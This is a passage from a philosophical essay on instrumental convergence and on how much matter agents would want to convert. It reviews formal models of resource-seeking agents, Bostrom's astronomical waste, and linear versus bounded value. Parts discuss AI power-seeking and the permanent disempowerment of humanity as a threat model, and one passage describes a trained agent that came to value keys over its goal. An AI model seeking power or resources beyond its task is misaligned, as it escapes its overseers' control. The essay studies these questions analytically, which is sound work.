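### A mathematical model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this argument. They were partly answering people who expected powerful machines to leave humanity alone. One of these was Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that machines would have no reason to take ours.

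Their universe consists of n regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and know-how. It divides the pool among the regions and keeps back whatever it doesn't want to use. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and an action may consume resources, return them or produce new ones. After finitely many steps the agent halts, and only the final state counts:

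U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Our home-loving agent, for example, would be indifferent to the asteroid belt in this sense.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no new resources. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that may borrow resources. Each of its actions returns at least what it borrowed, and at least one action yields something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no borrowed resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for the other regions if it borrows only what those plans leave unused.

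(Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and pays it back later. Strictly, this fits the definition only if a single time step is long enough to cover the payback, because otherwise the first action leaves the agent with less than it had. The same goes for probes, with a payback time that could run to millions of years.)

Lemma 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to region i and has a plan with only null actions there, adding a compatible cheap lunch in that region leaves the plan feasible and its utility unchanged. The lunch returns everything it borrows at each step, so the agent never has fewer resources for the other regions than under the original plan. Those regions end up in the same states as before, and the state of region i doesn't matter to the agent.

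Theorem 1 follows immediately: if a compatible cheap lunch exists for some optimal plan, then some optimal plan takes resources from region i. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so if one exists, the result holds whatever the agent values elsewhere. But this shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the resources, and it could do just as well by leaving them.

Theorem 2, the main result, gives conditions under which an optimal plan must take resources from region i, rather than merely being permitted to. Suppose that extra resources would make it possible to get more utility from the other regions than the agent could get without anything from region i, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply those resources. Then every optimal plan takes something from region i. For example, if the agent can get 10 at home without metal from the belt and 12 with it, no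 plan that leaves the belt alone can be optimal, because such a plan scores at most 10 plus a constant.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the extra resources would raise utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal plan still takes something from the region. In the example, the belt is worth 2 to the agent as raw material. If Δ is at most 1, the agent will draw on the belt. If Δ is 3, the theorem does not apply, and the outcome depends on which states of the belt the agent prefers.

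The theorems are weaker than they may sound. "Takes something" means one action that yields one new resource, so an agent that sets up a single solar panel in the belt and never goes back is consistent with all of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a worked example, the Bit Universe, to show a region being stripped.

### The Bit Universe

Each region in the Bit Universe has m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and each region has a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth.

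Suppose an agent has two regions, home and the belt, each with three cells set to 0. It gives home a weight of 1 and the belt a weight of 0. If it leaves the belt alone, it has to burn one home cell to get the energy to change another, and it ends with a score of 1. If it burns the whole belt, it can change all three home cells and score 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the regions the agent cares about contain, in total, at least as many 0s as the unvalued region has cells, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the unvalued region, or all but one.

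The agent burns the whole belt because its home region contains too many 0s. If the region already contained three 1s, the agent would gain nothing from the belt and could leave it untouched. If the region contained a single 0, burning one cell of the belt would be enough.

Giving the belt some weight doesn't necessarily protect it. Suppose three regions each have one usable cell. The first holds a 1, which is worth 1. The second and third hold 0s, which would be worth 2 and 3 if changed to 1s. The agent should burn the second cell and use the energy to change the third, for a total of 4. Burning the first cell instead would give only 3. So the region with the lowest weight is left alone, while one with a higher weight is burned. Without the second region, the agent would burn the first. How the agent treats a region it values therefore depends on the other regions and on what they already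 contain.

In this universe, the agent burns each 0 in a valued region or changes it to a 1, leaving at most one 0. It therefore never leaves such a region as it found it, unless the region was already nearly all 1s and Xs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take this to show that an agent either uses a region up or remakes it to suit its values. But they reach that result by allowing only one kind of preference, for more 1s. The general model also allows a utility function that is highest when the belt stays exactly as it is. An agent with that utility function would burn a cell only if the energy was worth more elsewhere than the cell was worth in place.

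### The assumptions behind the result

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit.

The model's most important assumption is probably that only the final state counts. An agent can spend a billion years collecting resources because the delay has no effect on its score. The model can't represent an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Agents in the model also have no preferences about their own actions, so they can't have a rule against taking what belongs to someone else, or dislike the work.

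The model assumes that having more resources never removes an option and that storing them has no downside. It also assumes that the agent's actions in one region affect other regions only through the resource pool, which rules out retaliation and other spillovers. These assumptions are quite doubtful for a region full of people but much safer for one full of rocks.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent is nearly omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, and that the model accounts for other agents only if its agent can predict them. They expect an imperfect maximiser to strip a region if it can work out how to. That seems right where the gain is large, but an agent with limited time to think might never consider the belt if the gain is tiny.

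They also argue that to show an agent will leave a region alone, one has to show that taking from it would use more resources than it yields. Plentiful energy elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent can take that too. This point holds up well outside the model. They apply it to the Earth, where a square metre of land gets on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in biomass. For a lifeless asteroid belt, the comparison depends almost entirely on transport.

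### Random desires

Gallow also rejects the assumption that agents care only about where things end up. The model treats getting a garden at home by burning the belt as the same outcome as getting that garden without burning it. Gallow calls this a "small world" decision, because the description of an outcome leaves out what the agent did. He thinks real decisions are "grand world" ones. A machine that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to collect atoms, and the model shouldn't rule that out by assumption.

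He then supposes that the agent's desires about these fuller outcomes are random. All outcomes satisfy the agent equally well on average, and scores above the average are as likely as scores equally far below it. Learning how much the agent likes one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. He proves that under these conditions, in a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. It is therefore as likely to prefer harvesting the belt as leaving it. With more than two acts, each has a minimum probability of being chosen, which is one in four for three acts and one in eight for four.

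Gallow does find that random agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their existing desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. The last tendency seems to favour taking resources. Suppose that leaving the belt alone leads to one possible future, while harvesting it leads to a further choice among three. Three times in four, the agent's favourite of the four futures will be one that starts with harvesting.

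But the number of choices an agent faces isn't proportional to the amount of matter it controls. A civilisation that stays on its home planet may face as many decisions as one that mines asteroids. Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that more choices needn't mean better odds of survival. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death, after which a survivor gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin by playing, so an agent that settles on a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A tendency towards more choices therefore isn't a tendency towards staying alive, let alone towards acquiring vast amounts of matter.

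The crux here is how strongly agents feel about the act of taking, compared with what they would gain from it. Let g be the gain from the belt's resources, and let the agent's attitude to the harvesting itself be a random number between −s and s. For g smaller than s, the probability that it harvests is

½ + g / 2s.

If the gain is 0.01 and attitudes range from −1 to 1, the probability of harvesting is 50.5%, which is almost Gallow's result. If attitudes range only from −0.02 to 0.02, it rises to 75%. If the range is narrower than −0.01 to 0.01, the agent always harvests, as in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model. Random sampling puts feelings about harvesting on the same scale as feelings about everything else, which seems unlikely for agents that evolved or were designed. Most people, for example, have strong feelings about stealing and almost none about whether their copper came from a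 mine or a meteorite.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney partially defends the thesis for power in general. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can choose from. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants becomes more achievable, practically every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

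Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as energy and computing power might have the second effect. He calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the others he draws, because supposing that these resources help with every possible end is a large idealisation. He also thinks real choices rarely have this clean structure, since most acts close off something.

For example, an agent that takes control of the asteroid belt and leaves it intact gains options and loses almost nothing. If it then melts the belt down, it loses the option of keeping the belt intact. The instrumental argument therefore supports acquiring matter much better than converting it, and an agent that wanted power above all would have some reason to take the belt and put off deciding what to do with it.

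When neither range of lotteries contains the other, power may not predict anything. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can work for every random agent. His proof uses four outcomes and compares two abilities. The first rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes is certain to get one of them if it rules out the fourth, but has only a 5/6 chance if it raises the probability of one it likes. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it if it rules out another, and a 1/2 chance if it raises its favourite's probability. Which ability gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent is happy with.

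His framework becomes more informative as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers find such power tempting unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. A civilisation with self-copying probes and no rivals within reach is perhaps as close to absolute power as physics allows, which lends some support to the instrumental argument for taking unused matter. But the first exception matters here, because an agent that is already nearly satisfied at home is the kind whose interest in distant matter is in doubt.

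Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power as such. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the overall tendency towards power should remain. The formula above supports this, since the probability stays above a half for any positive g, but a probability of 50.5% gives little basis for predicting that an agent will seek power.

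### How much agents would take, and from whom

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that power helps with many goals and asks how much of it agents would pursue. He separates three claims: that certain things would help a wide range of agents, that such agents are likely to pursue them, and that agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

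He finds the first two theorems of the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model unsurprising. Agents that care nothing for humanity won't treat it well, in the same way that he grinds coffee beans every morning without a thought for their welfare. The third theorem he sees as an ordinary problem about trade-offs, for which moral philosophers already have a range of solutions, including rules against certain acts, aversion to risk and limits on how much utility any outcome can have. He adds that someone has to set the weights in the Bit Universe. If designers gave the human region a high weight, cheap transfers would flow into it instead of out. (His restatement of the model adds up utility over all the time steps, where the original counts only the final state. On his version, a delay in improving a region would lower the agent's score.)

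These are good objections to the conclusion that machines will dispossess us, but most of them have little force for lifeless matter. Taking nickel from an asteroid belt isn't unfair to anyone, so Thorstad's agent with a conscience, who would refuse to rob the bank, could still mine the belt, just as he grinds the coffee. In the 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad asks how badly misaligned an agent must be to cause a catastrophe. One of his answers is that it must value some achievable goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Taking unused matter usually does no such harm, so a small benefit is enough to motivate it.

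His question about degree still applies. Most agents with a use for metal would probably take some from a dead belt. Going from there to 20 billion galaxies requires either a goal that can always use more resources or expansion that takes negligible effort throughout, and the theorems establish neither. His point about designers also applies, since anyone who builds the agent can give it a reason to stop. A limit on how far its probes may go would be much easier to specify than human values in general.

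### Would the matter become minds?

Instrumental reasoning alone might lead even an agent with a pointless goal, such as keeping a galaxy full of paperclips, to fill space with intelligence. Paperclips can't repair or defend themselves, so the agent needs something to guard them. It can't foresee every danger, so the guards have to be able to think. They also have to be nearby, because a message takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the paperclips could be gone before instructions arrived from the centre. The agent would therefore need many separate minds, each able to act alone and adapted to local conditions. If the same holds for most goals that involve keeping something safe over large distances, agents with very different goals would end up spreading thinking machines across the universe.

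This argument is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much of the matter would become minds, which depends on how dangerous the universe is. If the only threat to paperclips is an occasional meteorite, a few simple machines per star would be enough to guard them, and the rest of the matter would become paperclips. The agent also has a reason to keep these machines unintelligent. A mind clever enough to deal with any surprise might come to want something other than paperclips, and it is hard to ensure that neither it nor any of its successors ever does.

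The result also might not be good by anyone else's standards. The guards might have no experiences at all. If constant anxiety made them better at the job, they might have terrible ones, and an empty galaxy might well be better. Someone who values the spread of intelligence for its own sake could welcome the outcome in a way that someone who values happy lives could not.

### Ranking and acquiring

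The direct argument is that an agent ranks the possible states of the asteroid belt. The instrumental argument is that an agent would take the belt even if it were indifferent between those states. The two are easy to confuse because both imply that the agent is interested in the belt.

An agent can therefore prefer that matter be converted without acquiring it, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who would like the asteroid belt to contain forests, but has promised never to send out probes, prefers conversion but acquires nothing. An agent that cares only about its home planet and is short of energy acquires the belt, though it has no preference about how the belt is arranged. Some agents that prefer matter to stay unconverted acquire it to keep others from altering it.

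Whether the home-loving agent counts as favouring conversion depends on what we include in an outcome. If we include all the consequences, it does, because it ranks "belt turned into computers, home improved" above "belt untouched, home as before". But it favours conversion only while conversion benefits its home. If it finds a better source of energy at home, it stops caring what happens to the belt, whereas an agent that wants forests in the belt still wants them.

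The instrumental argument also gives little assurance that anything structured will remain. In the Bit Universe, the unvalued region ends up full of Xs. A mine or a power station is a structured configuration while it is running, because it serves a purpose, but it leaves behind slag and waste heat. Of the two arguments, only the direct one gives an agent a reason to care about the final state of the matter it has used.

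The agent might also leave the belt unused, either as a reserve against emergencies or to keep others from taking it. This would require converting very little matter. A probe that built a thousand-tonne outpost beside a star like the Sun would alter about one part in 10²⁴ of the system's mass, and the agent could leave the rest unchanged until it found a better use for it.

An agent could even keep stockpiling resources that no longer serve its original goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a simple artificial agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a more capable system would make the same mistake. If one did, it would value resources for their own sake, and it might keep gathering asteroids without ever intending to make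 anything from them.

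## How much matter a value system wants

An agent that prefers gardens to one dead asteroid belt may not care about converting a second belt, let alone every belt in 20 billion galaxies. The ranking claim requires only that the agent prefer some conversion to none. Whether it also wants to convert everything, and what it would give up to do so, depends on how fast value grows with resources.

Let R be the amount of matter an agent converts, counted in galaxies, and v(R) the value of the best thing it could make from that matter. On a linear view, doubling R doubles v. On a sublinear view, each galaxy adds less value than the one before, though the total may still grow without limit. On a bounded view, the total never exceeds a fixed limit.

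| View | Example formula | Galaxies converted if each costs a millionth | Largest risk of total loss worth taking to go from 10 galaxies to 20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | v = R | all 20 billion | 99.99999995% |
| Sublinear, no ceiling | v = ln(1 + R) | about a million | about 90% |
| Bounded | v = 1 − exp(−R) | about 14 | about 0.0045% |

In each row, the first small amount of matter adds value at a rate of 1 per galaxy, so the three agents start out equally keen. In the third column, converting a galaxy subtracts a millionth of a unit of value, and the agent stops when the next galaxy would add less than that. In the last column, conversion subtracts nothing, and an agent with ten galaxies can keep them or take a gamble that yields either all 20 billion or none.

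All three agents always prefer more to less, and would convert everything if that were free and safe. An agent with v = min(R, 1) is different, because after one galaxy it has no use for another. (The agent that wanted 32 paperclips was like this, apart from its doubts about whether it had counted correctly.)

On a linear view, value is proportional to matter because more matter can hold more copies of whatever is valuable. If a certain civilisation is the best use of one galaxy, two galaxies can hold two of them, and the second is worth as much as the first. This can sound odd because people with twice as much money are rarely twice as happy, but here the extra resources support a second civilisation instead of enriching the first.

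### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much value is lost, on a linear view, while starlight goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced nanotechnology could draw 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from one star, and that 10¹⁷ would be enough to run a human mind, with little more needed for its surroundings. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

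Bostrom puts this at about 10²⁹ lives per second. (A century has about three billion seconds, so the division gives 3 × 10²⁸.) For readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, he instead assumes ten billion biological humans per star and still gets more than 10¹³ lives per second. He also mentions an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but sets it aside because no known technology could use all that entropy.

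Both his figures assume that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption for such an advanced civilisation. They also assume that nobody can make up the lost time later. That seems reasonable for starlight, which is lost if nobody collects it, but less so for planets, which will still be there.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, although the numbers might seem like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point is worth as much as starting 10 million years earlier. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a long delay for a little extra safety. So an agent with a linear view has reason to want nearly all the matter it can reach, but very little reason to get it quickly.

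Bostrom argues that many people who aren't utilitarians should also regret the waste. This includes people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't count one person's good for less because many others are well off or because it comes later. He thinks these conditions can be loosened, provided that "some significant component of the good" meets them.

How large does the component have to be? Suppose an agent's values are

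v(R) = 1 − exp(−R) + wR,

with w equal to one-millionth. At the scale of one galaxy, the linear part hardly matters. Over 20 billion galaxies it adds 20,000, while the bounded part never adds more than 1. But suppose we set w so that the linear part contributes only 1% of the value of the best attainable future. Then the agent gets most of what it wants from the first few galaxies, and won't risk much for the rest. "A small linear component" can mean either of these, and they lead to very different behaviour.

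Bostrom also considers a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, the loss of possible lives doesn't make extinction bad. If nobody alive today will ever use the stars, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives (the world population when he wrote). That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease.

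But he thinks it unwise to assign less than a 1% chance to some people alive today reaching that future. They might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, so even a small chance could be worth an enormous amount. A person-affecting utilitarian then has to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives gain nothing from it.

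By Bostrom's figures, six billion minds of today's size would use less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the computing power available from one star. They would need other stars only to live longer or grow much larger. Bostrom admits that extra wealth doesn't seem to have made Bill Gates dramatically happier than people of more modest means, but he sees no clear reason why longer life and greater mental powers must follow the same pattern. If they do, a person-affecting view is effectively bounded. For mixed views that add other moral considerations, he says only that the amount of matter needed depends on which considerations are added.

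### Averages

An average utilitarian values the average welfare of everyone who exists. If n people have average welfare a, and a civilisation adds m people with average welfare b, the average changes by

m(b − a) / (n + m).

Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 8, and new settlements would give each inhabitant a welfare of 10. A thousand settlers would raise the average by 1, 9,000 would raise it by 1.8, and 99,000 would raise it by 1.98. No number of settlers could raise it by 2. Under average utilitarianism, the gain from adding people at any given quality of life is therefore bounded, and most of it comes from the first settlers. An average utilitarian might do better to use the matter to improve the lives of a few people.

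The result changes if the average includes everyone who has ever lived anywhere. If n is much larger than m, the formula is close to m(b − a)/n, which is proportional to m, so the gain from each settler is minute but hardly shrinks as more are added. But if the universe is full of aliens whose average welfare is 11, the same settlers lower the average, and an average utilitarian should leave the matter unused. It seems strange that the case for settling an empty galaxy should depend on how happy the inhabitants of another, unreachable galaxy are.

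### When ten galaxies are nearly enough

To see how weak a bounded preference can become, take

v(R) = 1 − exp(−R/k),

with k equal to one galaxy's resources. One galaxy gives the agent 63% of the ceiling, three give 95%, and ten give 99.995%. The other 20 billion galaxies together are worth less than 0.005% of what the agent could ever attain.

Suppose an agent with ten galaxies can send probes to all the rest, with a 0.01% chance that a copying error makes the probes turn on their builders and destroy everything. Its expected value is 0.9999 if it sends them and 0.99995 if it doesn't, so it should stay put, as it should for any risk above about one in 22,000. An agent that values galaxies linearly should send the probes even if they would almost certainly destroy it, because a one-in-a-million chance of 20 billion galaxies is worth 20,000 galaxies, far more than the ten it has.

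The bounded agent still prefers conversion. An eleventh galaxy would add about 0.003% of the ceiling, and a hundredth would add about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of it. Both gains are positive, so the bounded agent agrees with the linear agent about which outcome is better. But almost anything else it cares about will outweigh the second gain.

A cautious agent has good reason to want some spare territory. If each settlement independently has a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all of them is one in 10,000 with two settlements and one in a million with three. The agent might want a few dozen well-separated settlements, but this kind of insurance wouldn't require billions of galaxies.

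All of this depends on k, because a ceiling limits how much matter an agent wants only if the matter within reach can bring the agent close to that ceiling. If k were ten billion galaxies, the first ten galaxies would supply only about a billionth of the ceiling, and the agent would behave much like one with linear utility. Even all 20 billion galaxies within reach would bring it to only 86% of the ceiling.

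### A ceiling on the universe or on one's own contribution

Most people's intuitions suggest a low ceiling on how much matter a good future takes. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives on Earth or beyond, with no war and very little suffering. Many people would place this more than halfway from extinction to the best possible future. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources used, it is worth almost nothing compared with the best future, because it uses the resources of only one solar system. Someone with a linear view should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of this utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this preference looks fanatical and that it motivates bounded views, but they argue that most bounded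 views are nearly as demanding.

They first ask what the ceiling applies to, and they think the most natural answer is the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe, perhaps infinite, and very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations, so anything people from Earth do changes the total only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so within the range that humanity can affect, value rises almost in proportion to resources.

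This works for some curves and not for others. Let B be the value that already exists elsewhere. If v(x) = x/(x + k), humanity's contribution is

v(B + R) − v(B) = kR / ((B + k)(B + R + k)),

which is nearly proportional to R whenever B is much larger than R. But with the exponential curve from the last example,

v(B + R) − v(B) = exp(−B/k) × (1 − exp(−R/k)).

The background shrinks every gain by the same factor, so the shape of the curve doesn't change. Ten galaxies still provide 99.995% of the value humanity could add, and the agent still refuses the risky probes. For Moorhouse and MacAskill to be right about this curve, the range humanity can affect has to be small compared with k, not just compared with the universe. Someone who puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would probably choose a k large enough for that, but the size of the universe doesn't guarantee it.

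The alternative is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes. What happens elsewhere is then irrelevant, and a low ceiling does limit how much matter an agent wants. Forethought objects that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some level.

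For example, suppose aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and nobody on Earth knows which. Plan X adds 10 units either way. Plan Y adds 21 units if the aliens created none, and 1 if they created 10. The universe ends up with 10 or 20 units under X and 11 or 21 under Y, so Y gives it better prospects. But if an agent values its own contribution d at 1 − exp(−d), the expected value of X is 0.99995 and that of Y is only about 0.82. The agent picks X because X is certain to make a large difference, even though this worsens the universe's prospects.

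This is a serious problem for a theory of what is good, but it matters less for predicting what agents will want, since many people care about making a difference themselves.

### Counting goods and bads

A bounded view also has to combine good things with bad ones. An agent could subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the curve (joint counting), or apply the curve to each total and then subtract (separate counting). Compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future containing 5 units of good and no bad. With the exponential curve, joint counting gives the first future 1 − exp(−9) = 0.9999 and the second 0.993. Separate counting gives the first 0.99995 − 0.63 = 0.37 and leaves the second at 0.993. The first future is therefore better under joint counting but worse under separate counting.

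Forethought considers it more natural to count goods and bads separately, and shows that doing so makes an agent extremely intolerant of bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star achieves more than half the maximum value that goods can contribute, and that the curve for bads mirrors the curve for goods. If people settle 10²² stars and one part in 10²² goes badly, the bads add up to one star system's worth. They would remove more than half of the attainable value, and more goods couldn't make up the loss because their value is capped.

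For an agent deciding how much matter to convert, the consequence is surprising. Suppose a fixed small fraction q of everything it builds goes wrong. With separate counting, the value of converting R galaxies is

(1 − exp(−R)) − (1 − exp(−qR)) = exp(−qR) − exp(−R).

If q is one in a million, this peaks at about 14 galaxies, falls to 0.37 at a million galaxies, and is practically zero at 20 billion. The agent wants some conversion, consistent with the ranking claim, but prefers to leave almost all of the remaining matter unused, even if using it took no effort or resources. With joint counting, the same fraction of bads wouldn't stop the agent from wanting to convert more.

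The threshold of one part in 10²² depends on where the ceiling is. If it takes a galaxy of 100 billion stars to get halfway to the ceiling, the tolerable fraction rises to about one in 10¹¹. The threshold also depends on what counts as a separate bad. If every headache in an otherwise happy life counts, no real civilisation of any size could do well, but a careful one might if only whole lives of misery count.

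Joint counting has its own difficulties. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balance millions of galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the total from zero to more than half the ceiling, though the universe has barely changed. Joint counting can also favour extinction if there is no floor on how bad things can get. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a common-sense utopia scores 0.8 and the worst future scores −10,000, so a one-in-12,500 risk of the worst future cancels the value of an otherwise certain utopia. But if there is a floor and the world is close to it, an agent could accept a 50–50 gamble between adding an enormous amount of suffering and adding just enough good to offset the suffering already there.

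The essay concludes that a near-best future is easy to reach only on a narrow group of views, which put a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution and use joint counting. But a future can fall well short of the best and still be much better than bare rock. An agent with a low ceiling and separate counting may be very hard to satisfy, yet want only a few galaxies. The essay's argument that most views are demanding therefore doesn't show that most views favour converting everything.

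Someone unsure which kind of view is right could average the views after giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on each, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method. With equal confidence in one linear view and two bounded ones, it might give a common-sense utopia a score of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the weight of the linear view to less than a billionth, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible put more at stake on the linear view, at least when every option is better than extinction. They draw no firm conclusion because comparing value between theories is so difficult.

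### Variety

Linear views also imply that if some arrangement of matter produces the most value per kilogram, the best future consists of that arrangement repeated as many times as physics allows, as with utilitronium. Many people dislike this consequence, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), drawing on joint work with Christian Tarsney.

He asks readers to compare a world of excellent but very different lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. On most theories, the world of copies is better. Raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare of its happiest member would improve it, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so if only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good,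 and the world of copies is better than the original varied one.

MacAskill's alternative, saturationism, treats variety itself as valuable. He imagines a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and a small area around it. Each spot can only get so bright, so the thousandth near-copy of an experience adds less light than the first. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

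His toy version has nine cells in a three-by-three grid. A strongly positive experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and a cell that receives x units has brightness x/(x + 1). If the type at the middle of the top row has 18 units of welfare, six cells receive 3 units each, for a total value of 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Ten times as much welfare of the same type raises the value only to 5.8. Keeping the original 18 units but changing half of the experiences to the type at the middle of the bottom row raises it slightly more, to 5.85.

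Saturationism is bounded, but its ceiling could be extremely high. Forethought's essay suggests that lighting nearly the whole map would take trillions of trillions of forms of life or experience. In one of MacAskill's examples, getting more than halfway to the ceiling for a single type takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. Multiplying 10²⁴ forms by 10³⁶ replicas gives 10⁶⁰. On Bostrom's figures for computing power, 10²² stars could support about 10⁵⁴ century-long lives over a billion years, so an agent that counted lives could use all the matter in reach without getting near the ceiling. But MacAskill prefers to count experiences, and if each life contained a billion of them, the total would be 10⁶³ and the map could fill up. His numbers are only illustrations, so it's unclear whether a saturationist would ever run out of uses for matter.

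If aliens have experiences unlike any that people might have, those experiences don't affect the value of human expansion. In an infinite universe, though, aliens may already have had every possible kind of experience. MacAskill admits that this may well be our situation. On the simplest version of his view, nothing anyone added would then make the world better, so the preference for converting matter would disappear. He leans towards a version on which an addition still makes the world better, but only by an infinitesimal amount, enough to break ties.

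*The reified referent* reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill replied that he doesn't claim each person in the varied world is better off. This answers the objection only for people who already think that a world can be better without being better for anyone. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* accepts that variety matters but denies that it is an end in itself. On this account, people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so no theorist can work it out in advance. That would be a reason to put matter to use gradually and leave room for later generations to change course.

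MacAskill himself thinks the strongest objection concerns suffering. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, adding a vast amount of suffering to a world that already contains enough of the same kind makes almost no difference, so an agent could accept it in exchange for one life barely worth living. He can avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit, but then even the smallest chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome would outweigh everything else.

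### Distance

Sandberg and colleagues calculated that an agent whose values require continuing contact across its whole civilisation has a use for only about one part in 70,000 of the matter it could reach. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson calculated how much contact is possible at each distance.

He treats the distance that light can still cover, R_max = 16.6 billion light years, as a travel budget. A probe moving at a fraction F of light speed uses R/F of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance R. Each message between that galaxy and home then uses another R. If n messages are possible before the budget runs out,

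R/F + nR = R_max, so R = F × R_max / (1 + nF).

The share of the settled volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is therefore 1/(1 + nF)³. If probes travel at about 26% of light speed, half of the settlements can never send a message home, and at nearly light speed, seven-eighths can't. Slower probes leave a larger share of settlements in contact only because they reach fewer galaxies, since the distance within which a settlement can report back grows with probe speed.

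A conversation takes more than one message, and distance limits how many a settlement can exchange with home. The nearest large galaxy outside our gravitationally bound group is about 6 million light years away, which allows around 2,770 messages in all of future time. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light years, allows about 70. An agent that valued only settlements able to exchange a hundred messages with home would have a use for at most about 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies.

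Olson suggests that people might settle a galaxy even if no news could ever come back from it. He compares its inhabitants to great-great-grandchildren, whom people care about without expecting to meet them. On a linear view of happiness, the limit on contact makes no difference, because happiness counts equally whether or not anyone at home can see it. He also points out that expansion could continue without anyone at home wanting all of it, as long as the people in each new settlement saw some value in settling its neighbours.

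### Time

An agent may also care less about things because they happen later. Under exponential discounting at rate r, a benefit t years away counts for exp(−rt) of the value it would have now. *Temporal discounting*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this pure time preference from doubt about whether a future benefit will arrive.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom said his conclusion could survive "some degree" of discounting, but the rate can't be very high. If the weight of a benefit halves every ten years, roughly a 7% annual rate, then 10³⁸ lives 1,270 years from now count for less than one life today. A journey across the Virgo Supercluster would take millions of years.

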